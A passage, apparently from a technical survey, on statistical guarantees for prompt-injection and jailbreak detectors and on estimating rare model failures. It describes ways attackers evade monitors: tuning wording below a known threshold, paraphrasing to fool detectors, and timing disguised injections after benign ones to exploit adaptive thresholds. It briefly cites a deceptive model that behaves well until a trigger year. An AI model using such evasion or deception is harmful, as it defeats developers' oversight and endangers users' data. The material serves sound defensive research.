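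High catch rates need many calibration attacks. To guarantee a 99.9% catch rate, the developer needs 0.001 × (n + 1) to be at least 1, so n must be at least 999. With fewer attacks, k is zero and the developer can meet the guarantee only by blocking everything. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score in the calibration set, so a single low-scoring attack can lower it into the range of ordinary mail.

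The guarantee also holds for a useless detector. If the scores were random numbers, a threshold calibrated to catch 99.9% of attacks would also block about 99.9% of harmless messages. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee always holds but that its usefulness depends mainly on the scores. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate alongside any conformal bound on misses.

### What the guarantee averages over

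The 99.9% is an average over both the new attack and the choice of calibration set. A developer has only one calibration set, and its threshold may be better or worse than average. If the 999 attacks are independent draws, the chance that the threshold misses more than a share x of future attacks is (1 − x)^999. The threshold therefore has a 37% chance of missing more than 0.1% and a 5% chance of missing more than 0.3%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold catches at least 99.9% of attacks needs 2,995 calibration attacks, the same number that a clean held-out test needs for a bound of 0.1%.

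The catch rate varies less from one calibration set to another when the sets are larger. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the actual rate is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. Developers can also choose a stricter threshold so that the bound holds with a stated probability for the calibration set they have. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives an algorithm that does this for false alarms.

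The guarantee also averages over kinds of attack. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second has 90% coverage. A detector could likewise catch every clumsy template, miss every well-disguised injection and still meet a 90% guarantee, as long as only a tenth of the calibration attacks were well disguised. An attacker who learned this would send only well-disguised injections.

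A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each known kind of attack, but a 99.9% guarantee then needs 999 examples of each. Guaranteeing detection of new kinds is harder. Suppose a set of 999 calibration attacks uses only 20 strategies, and the next attacker uses a 21st from the same source as the others. The developer can rank the new strategy against only 20 exchangeable ones, so the highest guarantee that doesn't require blocking everything is 20/21, or about 95%.

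### Conf-Guard and multi-turn jailbreaks

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal calibration to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. A user might start with harmless questions and work towards a forbidden one. Conf-Guard scores the conversation after each response, before the user sees it, and ends the conversation if the score indicates too much danger.

Conf-Guard calibrates its threshold using the highest suspicion score in each malicious conversation, up to and including the first harmful response. (The paper uses the opposite scale, where low scores mean danger.) Any threshold at or below that score would have stopped the conversation in time. If the model refused throughout, any threshold will do. The method ranks these scores as above. If the calibration conversations and the new one are exchangeable, and the developer chose the scoring function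 independently of them, the theorem guarantees that Conf-Guard stops a new malicious conversation in time with probability at least γ. The attack success rate is therefore at most 1 − γ.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on six datasets. In four of them, one language model attacked another using 13 published strategies across ten topics. The attacker was Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1, and the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. In the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered prompts from human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. Each pairing has a default version and a "compliant" version, whose instructions make the target easier to jailbreak. The targets labelled their own responses as harmful or not. Three people checked a tenth of the jailbreak conversations in the compliant datasets and agreed with 95.5% of the machine labels.

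The table shows the results at the setting where Conf-Guard wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations. The guaranteed limit is 1 − γ at that setting.

| Attacks | Target | Guaranteed limit on attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, compliant | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, default | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 26.5% | 10.1% |
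| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, compliant | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Human red-teamers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| Human red-teamers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, compliant | 55.5% | 47.2% |

The measured rate in the first row is slightly above its limit, but the excess is well within chance, since 7 attacks succeeded in 208 conversations and the limit allows an average of about 6. Across all 78 combinations of dataset, setting and underlying classifier, Zhang and colleagues found no violation beyond sampling noise. The practical value of the guarantee varies widely. Against human attacks on the compliant model, a developer who accepts 5% false refusals can guarantee only that at most 55.5% of attacks succeed. With the same underlying classifier and false refusals held to 1%, 75% of those attacks succeeded.

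Zhang and colleagues took these settings from a sweep of γ, and they advise developers to fix γ in advance according to how much risk they can accept. No developer could have fixed γ at 99.9% with these data, because the largest calibration sets hold 416 conversations, which allow a γ of at most 99.76%. The calibration sets with human attacks each hold fewer than 180.

Conformal calibration doesn't make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless conversations. On the hardest dataset, the classifier WildGuard alone let through 62.9% of attacks at a 5% false refusal rate. Adding a second score, which measures how far a response lies from a collection of harmless ones, reduced this to 47.2%.

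### Whether the attackers faced the guard

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the attackers could adapt to the target's answers but apparently not to Conf-Guard. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated attacker attacking the guardrails, but the setup suggests that they applied the stopping rule to conversations they had already recorded. They divided each dataset into fixed parts and tried 201 values of γ on them. The attacker's instructions specify a topic and a strategy but don't mention a guard, a score or a threshold. In a printed example, the conversation continues to the sixth turn even though Conf-Guard flags the second. The human red-teamers had written their prompts for an earlier dataset.

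Zhang and colleagues also broke exchangeability on purpose by calibrating on ten of the 13 strategies and testing on the other three (ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door). The measured rates still met the guarantee in most cases but not all; one failure came with Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard 2. This is encouraging for a developer worried about ordinary attacks that are missing from the calibration set. However, the three test strategies came from the same attacking model as the other ten, and nobody had designed them to get past Conf-Guard.

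### An attacker who has seen the threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it sounds. They imagine a developer who makes conversations exchangeable by picking attackers at random from a finite pool and asking each to jailbreak the model as best she can. Each attacker's later turns will depend on her earlier ones, but the theorem only needs whole conversations to be exchangeable.

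The argument works if the next attacker comes from the same pool and attacks under the same conditions. But the developer computes the threshold from the calibration conversations, so nobody in them could have reacted to it. Suppose the next attacker has a copy of the detector and knows the threshold. She can reword her requests until every score falls just below it. With 999 calibration conversations and a 99.9% guarantee, her score would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the lowest of the thousand under the rank argument, but she has deliberately made it the lowest. Choosing her at random from the pool doesn't help, because she behaves differently once she knows the threshold.

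*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that if attackers alter their inputs after calibration, a network intrusion detector's catch rate becomes the share of altered inputs that the old threshold still flags. That share can drop to zero. Some conformal methods allow for alterations within a stated limit, such as a few changed words.

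The developer could hire a second group to attack the system with the guard running, keep the threshold fixed, and count the successful attacks. That gives an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound on the success rate of attackers from the same pool with the same access and the same amount of time. Recalibrating on the second group's conversations would be worse, because the next attacker would face a threshold that the group never tested.

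### Detecting an unfamiliar source of attacks

Conformal calibration can also help a developer notice that attacks have changed. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, watch a stream of attack prompts and test whether any known source could have produced it. A source here is an attack method applied to a particular model. Their detector, Persist-3, measures how far each prompt's internal representation in the model lies from the typical representation for each source. It converts the distance into a conformal p-value:

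p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).

With 99 calibration prompts, a new prompt farther out than all of them gets a p-value of 0.01. By the earlier rank argument, a prompt from the source has at most a 1% chance of a p-value that low.

A single unusual prompt is weak evidence of an attack, so Persist-3 averages −ln p over the last ten prompts, separately for each known source. It then takes the smallest average, which comes from the source that best fits those prompts. If this minimum stays at or above a threshold τ for three steps in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm. Each decision therefore depends on the last 12 prompts.

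The false-alarm bound assumes that the developer fixes the detector and threshold before the stream begins, and that the calibration prompts from each source are independent draws. The stream must consist of segments, each made of independent prompts from a single distribution. When the last 12 prompts all come from one known source, the chance of an alarm at a given moment is at most

exp[−2 × 10.98 × (τ − μ)² / b²],

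where μ is the average value of −ln p for prompts from that source, b is ln(n + 1), and τ is greater than μ. The 10.98 comes from the overlap between the three windows, which together carry about as much information as 11 independent prompts. With 99 calibration prompts, μ is typically close to 1, and a threshold of 3 gives a bound of 1.6%. Qian and colleagues choose τ using validation data, and they note that the formula alone doesn't then guarantee any false-alarm rate fixed in advance.

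Qian and colleagues tested the method on 11 attack sources and four models, treating each source in turn as unknown. In streams of 1,000 prompts, the attacker switched to the unknown source halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches. Another method, SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When SR-DKW was limited to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, so its advantage seems to come from using older evidence. The drawback is that evidence from before a switch can keep affecting SR-DKW, whereas Persist-3 discards evidence from an old source after 12 prompts.

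Both methods also helped existing guardrails. Qian and colleagues replayed streams containing 1,729 jailbreaks that had originally worked, and assumed that every prompt sent for stricter review after an alarm would do no harm. Adding Persist-3 to Prompt Guard 2 raised the share of these jailbreaks stopped from 30.4% to 37.4%, and adding SR-DKW raised it to 40.0%. Persist-3 also sent an extra 12.1% of the prompts in those streams for review.

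An attacker could try to avoid detection in several ways. Sources farther from the nearest known source were detected more often, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods, so an attacker could try to imitate a known method. The theorem doesn't cover streams in which the attacker switches sources more often than every 12 prompts, and detection got worse when Qian and colleagues mixed known attacks with unknown ones. An attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the last answer also breaks the assumption that prompts are independent. The sender of the newsletter with the hidden salary request may need only one email, which gives Persist-3 no stream to examine.

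### Injection detectors with a fixed threshold

The two studies above concern jailbreaks. *Confidently Wrong* tests the prompt injection detectors ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt Guard 2, the latter in two sizes (86 million and 22 million parameters). It calibrates on harmless text instead of attacks, setting each detector's threshold so that about 1% of harmless direct prompts trigger a false alarm. This is nearly the conformal rule, applied to false alarms. It then keeps the same thresholds for other kinds of text.

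| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Documents with a hidden scam or misinformation | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Documents with a hidden change of task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Harmless direct prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
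| Harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

Even the false-alarm rate rose well above 1% on new kinds of text, because the harmless documents were not exchangeable with the calibration prompts, although nobody had written them to provoke alarms. Misses were most common for instructions that change the model's task without adding harmful content, such as telling it to answer in emoji. In further tests, Prompt Guard 2 responded to harmful wording but hardly at all to whether an instruction was hidden in a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave the same harmless-sounding instruction a much lower attack score inside a coherent document than on its own.

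Few of the attacks that the detectors missed would have looked doubtful enough to send to a person for review, because the detectors rated them, on average, only 0.1% to 0.7% likely to be attacks.

Recalibrating on harmless documents restores the 1% false-alarm rate, but ProtectAI-v2 then missed 99.3% of the task-changing injections and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.0%, because their scores barely separate these attacks from ordinary documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model used as a detector, separated them fairly well but missed 80.5% at its original threshold, so recalibration is more promising for it.

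*Confidently Wrong* also tested a simple adaptive attack. Another model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, and the attacker kept the one the detector scored as least suspicious. The miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI-v2. But the rewritten attacks worked less often on the target model. The success rate fell from 38.5% for the originals to 15.4% for the versions chosen to evade Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% for those chosen to evade ProtectAI-v2. Of the rewritten attacks, 15.4% both got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 16.5% did both against ProtectAI-v2.

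Those combined rates are lower than in the paper's larger test, where 23% and 29% of unaltered injections got past the same detectors and worked on the same model. This attacker fooled the detectors much more often but apparently hijacked the model no more often. An attacker who also checked whether each paraphrase worked, and kept the original when it did better, should do at least as well as with the originals alone. A catch rate measured on fixed attacks would badly overstate how many rewritten attacks these detectors catch, but the rate of successful hijacks would not necessarily rise by the same amount.

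### Repairs for a changing attack distribution

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal methods to data that are not exchangeable because the mix of inputs has changed in a known way. It does this by weighting the calibration cases. Suppose half the calibration attacks arrived by email and half through web pages, but 80% of future attacks will arrive by email. Each email attack then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each web attack a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The developer sets the threshold by adding up weights instead of counting ranks, including the new attack's weight in the total. Because the weights are uneven, the developer needs about 1,600 calibration attacks instead of 999 to catch 99.9% of attacks without blocking every email.

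Reweighting the calibration attacks works when the developer knows the new mix of attack types and the attacks of each type stay the same. An adaptive attacker may write text that had almost no chance of appearing in the calibration set. The correct weight for that text is then very large or undefined, and reweighting the old attacks cannot show how the detector will score it.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) don't require the developer to know the shift. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, they prove that the catch rate is at least

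1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ.

Here wᵢ is a weight the developer fixes in advance for calibration attack i, scaled so that all the weights, including one for the new attack, add up to 1. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if that attack and the new one swap places, from 0 (no change) to 1. If every distance is 0.02, a 99.9% guarantee falls to 97.9% at worst. A developer can give recent attacks more weight in the hope that they resemble the next one. But the developer can't measure the distance to an attack nobody has written yet, and it may be close to 1 if the attacker designs the attack to score below the threshold, which would leave no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues mention both repairs but leave them to future work.

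Gibbs and Candès (2021) drop every assumption about where the data come from. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, they adjust the target miss rate after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the detector missed attack t and 0 if it caught it, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ and makes the detector stricter, while a catch raises it slightly. Once αₜ reaches zero, the software blocks everything, so no more misses can occur until it rises again. Since αₜ can therefore never fall below −η, adding up the adjustments over T attacks shows that the number of misses is at most αT + (α₁ + η)/η. If α and α₁ are both 1% and η is 0.005, there can be at most three more misses than 1% of the attacks, whatever the attacker does.

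The limit applies to the running total of misses, so they can still come in bursts. Suppose an attacker first sends 10,000 crude injections and the detector catches them all. Each catch raises αₜ by 0.00005, which takes it from 0.01 to 0.51 and moves the threshold near the middle of the calibration scores. The attacker then switches to a well-disguised injection. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00495, so about 100 disguised injections can get through in a row before the software blocks everything. The attacker then has about 100 salary files, although the overall miss rate is still about 1%, as guaranteed.

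The method also requires feedback after each attack on whether the detector missed it. The owner of the salary file may not learn of a missed attack for months, if ever, and αₜ won't fall until then. False alarms are easier to track, because users who notice a legitimate email is missing can report it. Adaptive conformal inference is therefore better suited to limiting how often a detector blocks harmless mail than how many injections it misses.

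## Estimating violations too rare to observe

Held-out tests and conformal thresholds both need more cases as the target rate falls. Very low rates still matter, because an assistant that leaked a file for one in every million injected emails would leak a thousand files over a billion emails. Researchers have therefore adapted methods that physicists and engineers use to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting failures. These methods make failures more common in the test and correct for it afterwards, estimate the chance of failure through a chain of more likely events, or extrapolate from near misses. None of the studies in this section tested prompt injection. Some measured related behaviour, such as harmful answers, and others measured much less related behaviour, such as arithmetic mistakes.

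### Why counting runs out

A tester must observe many failures to estimate a failure rate precisely. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the tester expects np failures, and the relative standard error of the measured rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p trials. That is ten million trials if the failure rate is one in 100,000, and 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

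A failure can be rare for two reasons. One email in a million might work every time, or every email might work once in a million tries because the model samples its output at random. The average rate is one in a million in both cases, but an attacker who finds the email that always works can leak a file whenever she likes. Most studies isolate one source of chance, either by drawing random inputs and making the model always choose its most probable token, or by fixing the input and letting only the output vary.

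In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models, given random inputs, would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. They studied tokens for which this happens between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs, and ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates. They then compared two kinds of estimate that use far fewer runs. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, while activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to the rare outcome. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than counting how often the token came up in a random sample.

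Wu and Hilton care about such small probabilities because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. An attacker can also change the inputs, and can do so at any time.

### Importance sampling with numbers

In importance sampling, the tester draws cases from a proposal, a distribution in which failures are more common than in the reference distribution. Each case x gets a weight that undoes the change:

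w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of drawing x from the reference distribution and Q(x) the probability of drawing it from the proposal. The estimate is the average of w(x)V(x), where V is 1 for a violation, as before.

Suppose 0.1% of the emails in the reference distribution contain a fake approval, such as "your manager has already agreed to this". The assistant forwards the salary file for 1% of those emails and for none of the others, so the true rate is 1 in 100,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary draws would probably find no leaks. The tester instead draws half of the 10,000 test emails from those with fake approvals, and gives each of these a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of the 5,000 emails with fake approvals leak the file, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five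 million emails for the same precision.

Now suppose the tester has overlooked that one email in 10,000 hides its instruction in a calendar invitation, and that the assistant obeys 90% of these. The true rate is then 10 in 100,000. With the same proposal, the 5,000 emails without fake approvals contain an average of 0.5 such invitations, and there is a 64% chance that none leaks the file. If none does, the estimate is still about 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. If one does, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000. The estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but most tests produce an estimate ten times too low, with a narrow interval that excludes the true rate.

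Effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, would not help here. It measures how unequal the weights are, and all 50 observed leaks have the same weight, so it looks perfect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that observed weights cannot establish that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

To get an upper bound, a tester can treat the 5,000 other emails as an ordinary run with no leaks. Their leak rate could be as high as 0.06%, or 60 in 100,000. A run of 10,000 ordinary draws with no leaks would have given a bound of 30 in 100,000. Importance sampling made the estimate for fake approvals much more precise, but it doubled the bound for all other emails because it used half the test emails on fake approvals.

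### Learning where to sample

Testers can let early failures guide the proposal. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this for school mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. The method began by sampling all values equally, then repeatedly shifted towards the values that appeared in failures. Failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. However, Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, which most resemble a defence with no observed failures.

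In that study the inputs varied, and a majority vote over several answers removed much of the randomness in the output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead fixed the request and estimated how often the model's random sampling would produce a harmful answer. Their proposal was an unsafe version of the same model, made by activation steering. They took the difference between the model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote.

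The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If every token in a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the unsafe model, the answer's weight is about 1/17,000. To keep these differences small, Angell and colleagues blended the two models' token probabilities, or switched from the unsafe model to the original after the opening of the answer. They then searched for the combination of steering, blending and switching that should give the least variable estimates.

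Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Importance sampling could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples instead of the 10,000 used in the plain count. It also reduced the number of samples needed to measure flattery and invented facts in responses to harmless questions.

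The comparison with plain counting supports estimates down to about one in 10,000. It did not include requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so little evidence confirms much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

Yang and colleagues checked their estimates for much rarer events by choosing events whose true probabilities they could calculate. They too fixed the prompt, and mostly estimated the probability that a given token would appear anywhere in the output. They sampled from a proposal model, a copy of the original with altered weights, which they trained to produce the token more often while penalising it for diverging from the original. When the penalty was too weak, the copy concentrated on a few ways of producing the token and the estimates were far too low.

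With an adjustable penalty, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, even with training included. But on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, about one in 20 estimates was wrong by more than a factor of 16. The models tested were small, and no one has shown similar accuracy for an agent's leaks.

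### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. It does need a score that shows how close each case came to failure, and it breaks the rare event into steps:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level).

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write far too much. Its version, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It makes small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that makes the response shorter than the shortest of those 100 responses, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Then it repeats the process. The table shows the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort.

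| Minimum response length | Share of cases at the previous level | Estimated share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 492 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| 1,022 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| 2,243 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| 6,000 tokens | 23.3% | 0.023% |

This took 3,700 model runs. The same number of ordinary draws would contain, on average, about one response of 6,000 tokens, too few for a useful estimate.

RareTrap requires only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models. Besides Sonnet 4.6, Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and ten models with downloadable weights. For the downloadable models, they removed randomness from the output and also measured repetitive text. The two commercial models used their providers' normal random sampling, so chance affected both the prompt and the response.

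The prompts were computer-generated strings built from the vocabulary of a second, small model. Changing this second model changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of a response over 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of what happens in ordinary use. In the four cases where they also ran a plain count, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the count's 95% interval. They did not make this check for much smaller probabilities.

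Eshra and colleagues distinguish this kind of estimation from automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make a model fail. The search is designed to favour prompts that work, so it may find ten emails that leak the salary file without showing how often such emails occur in any reference distribution. An estimate that one email in a million succeeds, however, doesn't show how hard a successful email is to find.

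Splitting can also miss a route to failure. If emails similar to a successful injection all get low scores, the early levels will probably discard them, and small changes to the surviving emails may never lead back to that injection. Scoring is also difficult because the assistant either forwards the file or doesn't, so the tester would need some measure of partial progress, such as the probability the model assigns to opening the file.

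Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem of random inputs and a fixed output rule. Small changes to text can have erratic effects, so they changed the model's internal activations instead. Their score was the target token's margin over the most likely other token, which is negative until the model chooses the target. They tested 256 target tokens on models with one, two and four layers.

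For the rarest tokens, methods that searched through input text often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting avoided many of these failures, but it relied on a fitted distribution of activations. Some of its estimates were much too low where that distribution had the wrong tails. The main alternative, an activation method from Wu and Hilton's study, tended to overestimate.

The better method depended on the cost of each kind of error. Under one standard measure, with q the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the loss is

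ln(p̂/q) + q/p̂ − 1.

An estimate ten times too high gets a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. The rival method won under this measure because it erred towards overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting won on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. They designed a loss that has an adjustable penalty for underestimates and stays finite when the estimate is zero. A company deciding whether to let an assistant send files would want a heavy penalty for underestimates, but a method that usually overestimates still doesn't provide an upper confidence bound.

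Splitting can also work on outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically moves its sampling budget to partly written responses that seem more likely to end in failure. The method chooses these responses using the model's internal representations, and the original model writes all the text.

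### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider both sources of chance in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This is p(t, a) from the first section, for one task and one text. They measure this probability for each test query, then forecast the largest value among many more queries from the same source.

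The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that among the highest scores

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then set the share to 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then 0.2% (10^−2.67) for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have found nothing.

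Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance, and in most experiments the behaviour being measured was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could compute directly. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have missed badly. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

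They also forecast the chance that a set of queries, each answered once, would produce at least one harmful response. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to work. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. For substances where the most successful of 100 queries had worked less than half the time, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Other tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with random system prompts instead of hostile queries. In all these experiments, the forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test.

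Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan automated red-teaming. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing by forecast identified the model that would find the worse query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that more often did so. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts in this test tended to be slightly too high, especially for larger budgets.

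The forecast assumes that the straight line continues to hold for queries that nobody has tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that several common distributions don't have a tail that follows such a line, and that the test must include the kinds of task that cause the worst failures. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none that use it, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

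Angell and colleagues combined their method with this kind of forecast. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst of the rest. The predictions closely matched the results. But they appear to have split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request would have had versions in both parts. The match is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict results for new kinds of requests.

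### What an attacker would have to do

These forecasts apply to an attacker who draws many attempts from the measured distribution without learning from the results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such repeated jailbreak attempts by placing a beta distribution on the unknown success probability and updating it with the successes and failures seen so far.

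The red-teaming result is consistent with this limit, because the models wrote their queries independently and the tester kept the best. Jones and colleagues describe the adversaries in their misuse tests as non-adaptive, and note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model's behaviour.

Angell and colleagues' paraphrases show how much such an adjustment could matter. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million tries. For the worst of 25 paraphrases of that request, the estimate was 28%. A model wrote the paraphrases, and they were not designed to get past any safeguard. An attacker who noticed which wording worked would reuse it.

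## Why a bound for one input distribution does not bind an attacker who searches

The methods described so far estimate or bound the injection success rate under a distribution that the tester fixed in advance. An attacker can then choose a different distribution, including one containing only a single text that works.

### A tiny average and an attack that always works

Write x for a task together with an attack text, and p(x) for the chance of success that the first section called p(t, a). A test on a reference distribution D bounds

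R(D) = the average of p(x) over cases drawn from D.

The attacker then studies the defence and picks her own distribution D′, so the company's losses depend on R(D′). Her best choice is to put all the weight on the case with the highest p(x), and the test does not bound that maximum.

Suppose the office assistant obeys any email that contains the phrase "under clause 7 of the retention schedule" and ignores every other injection. If D produces the phrase once in a million emails, R(D) is one in a million. A test of 2,995 emails will almost certainly find no successful injections, and the resulting bound of 0.1% will be correct. An attacker who knows the phrase still succeeds every time, even if D never produces it and R(D) is exactly zero.

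A low average limits how common effective texts can be under D. If R(D) is at most 0.3%, texts that work at least half the time can make up at most 0.6% of D. Among a million equally likely texts, up to 6,000 could work that often, and an attacker needs only one of them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise notes that a machine learning model with low expected risk can still do arbitrarily badly on any particular input. The forecast by Jones and colleagues falls between average and worst-case risk because it covers the worst query among a stated number of draws from D.

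A given assistant may have no magic phrase, since some tasks may resist every text an attacker could write. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* allows for this by assuming that a share π of requests never succeeds, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π however many attempts the attacker makes. But a developer can't determine from a clean test on draws from D whether the best attack always succeeds or never does.

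### The attacker chooses last

The tester usually chooses attack texts before the attacker does. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that a static benchmark fixes its attack texts before anyone deploys the defence. If attackers also had to commit to their emails before the developer chose a defence, an average over those emails would describe the risk well. Keeping the test cases secret prevents the developer from tuning the defence to them, as explained in the section on held-out tests, but the attacker still chooses her emails after the tester and has no reason to draw them from D.

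Computer scientists have proved how much it matters whether the input is chosen before or after the random draw for one family of randomised methods, linear sketches. A linear sketch multiplies a long list of numbers by a random matrix to produce a shorter list, which software can use to estimate a property of the original, such as its Euclidean length. For any list chosen before the software draws the matrix, the estimate is probably accurate. This is stronger than a guarantee about an average list because it applies to each list separately.

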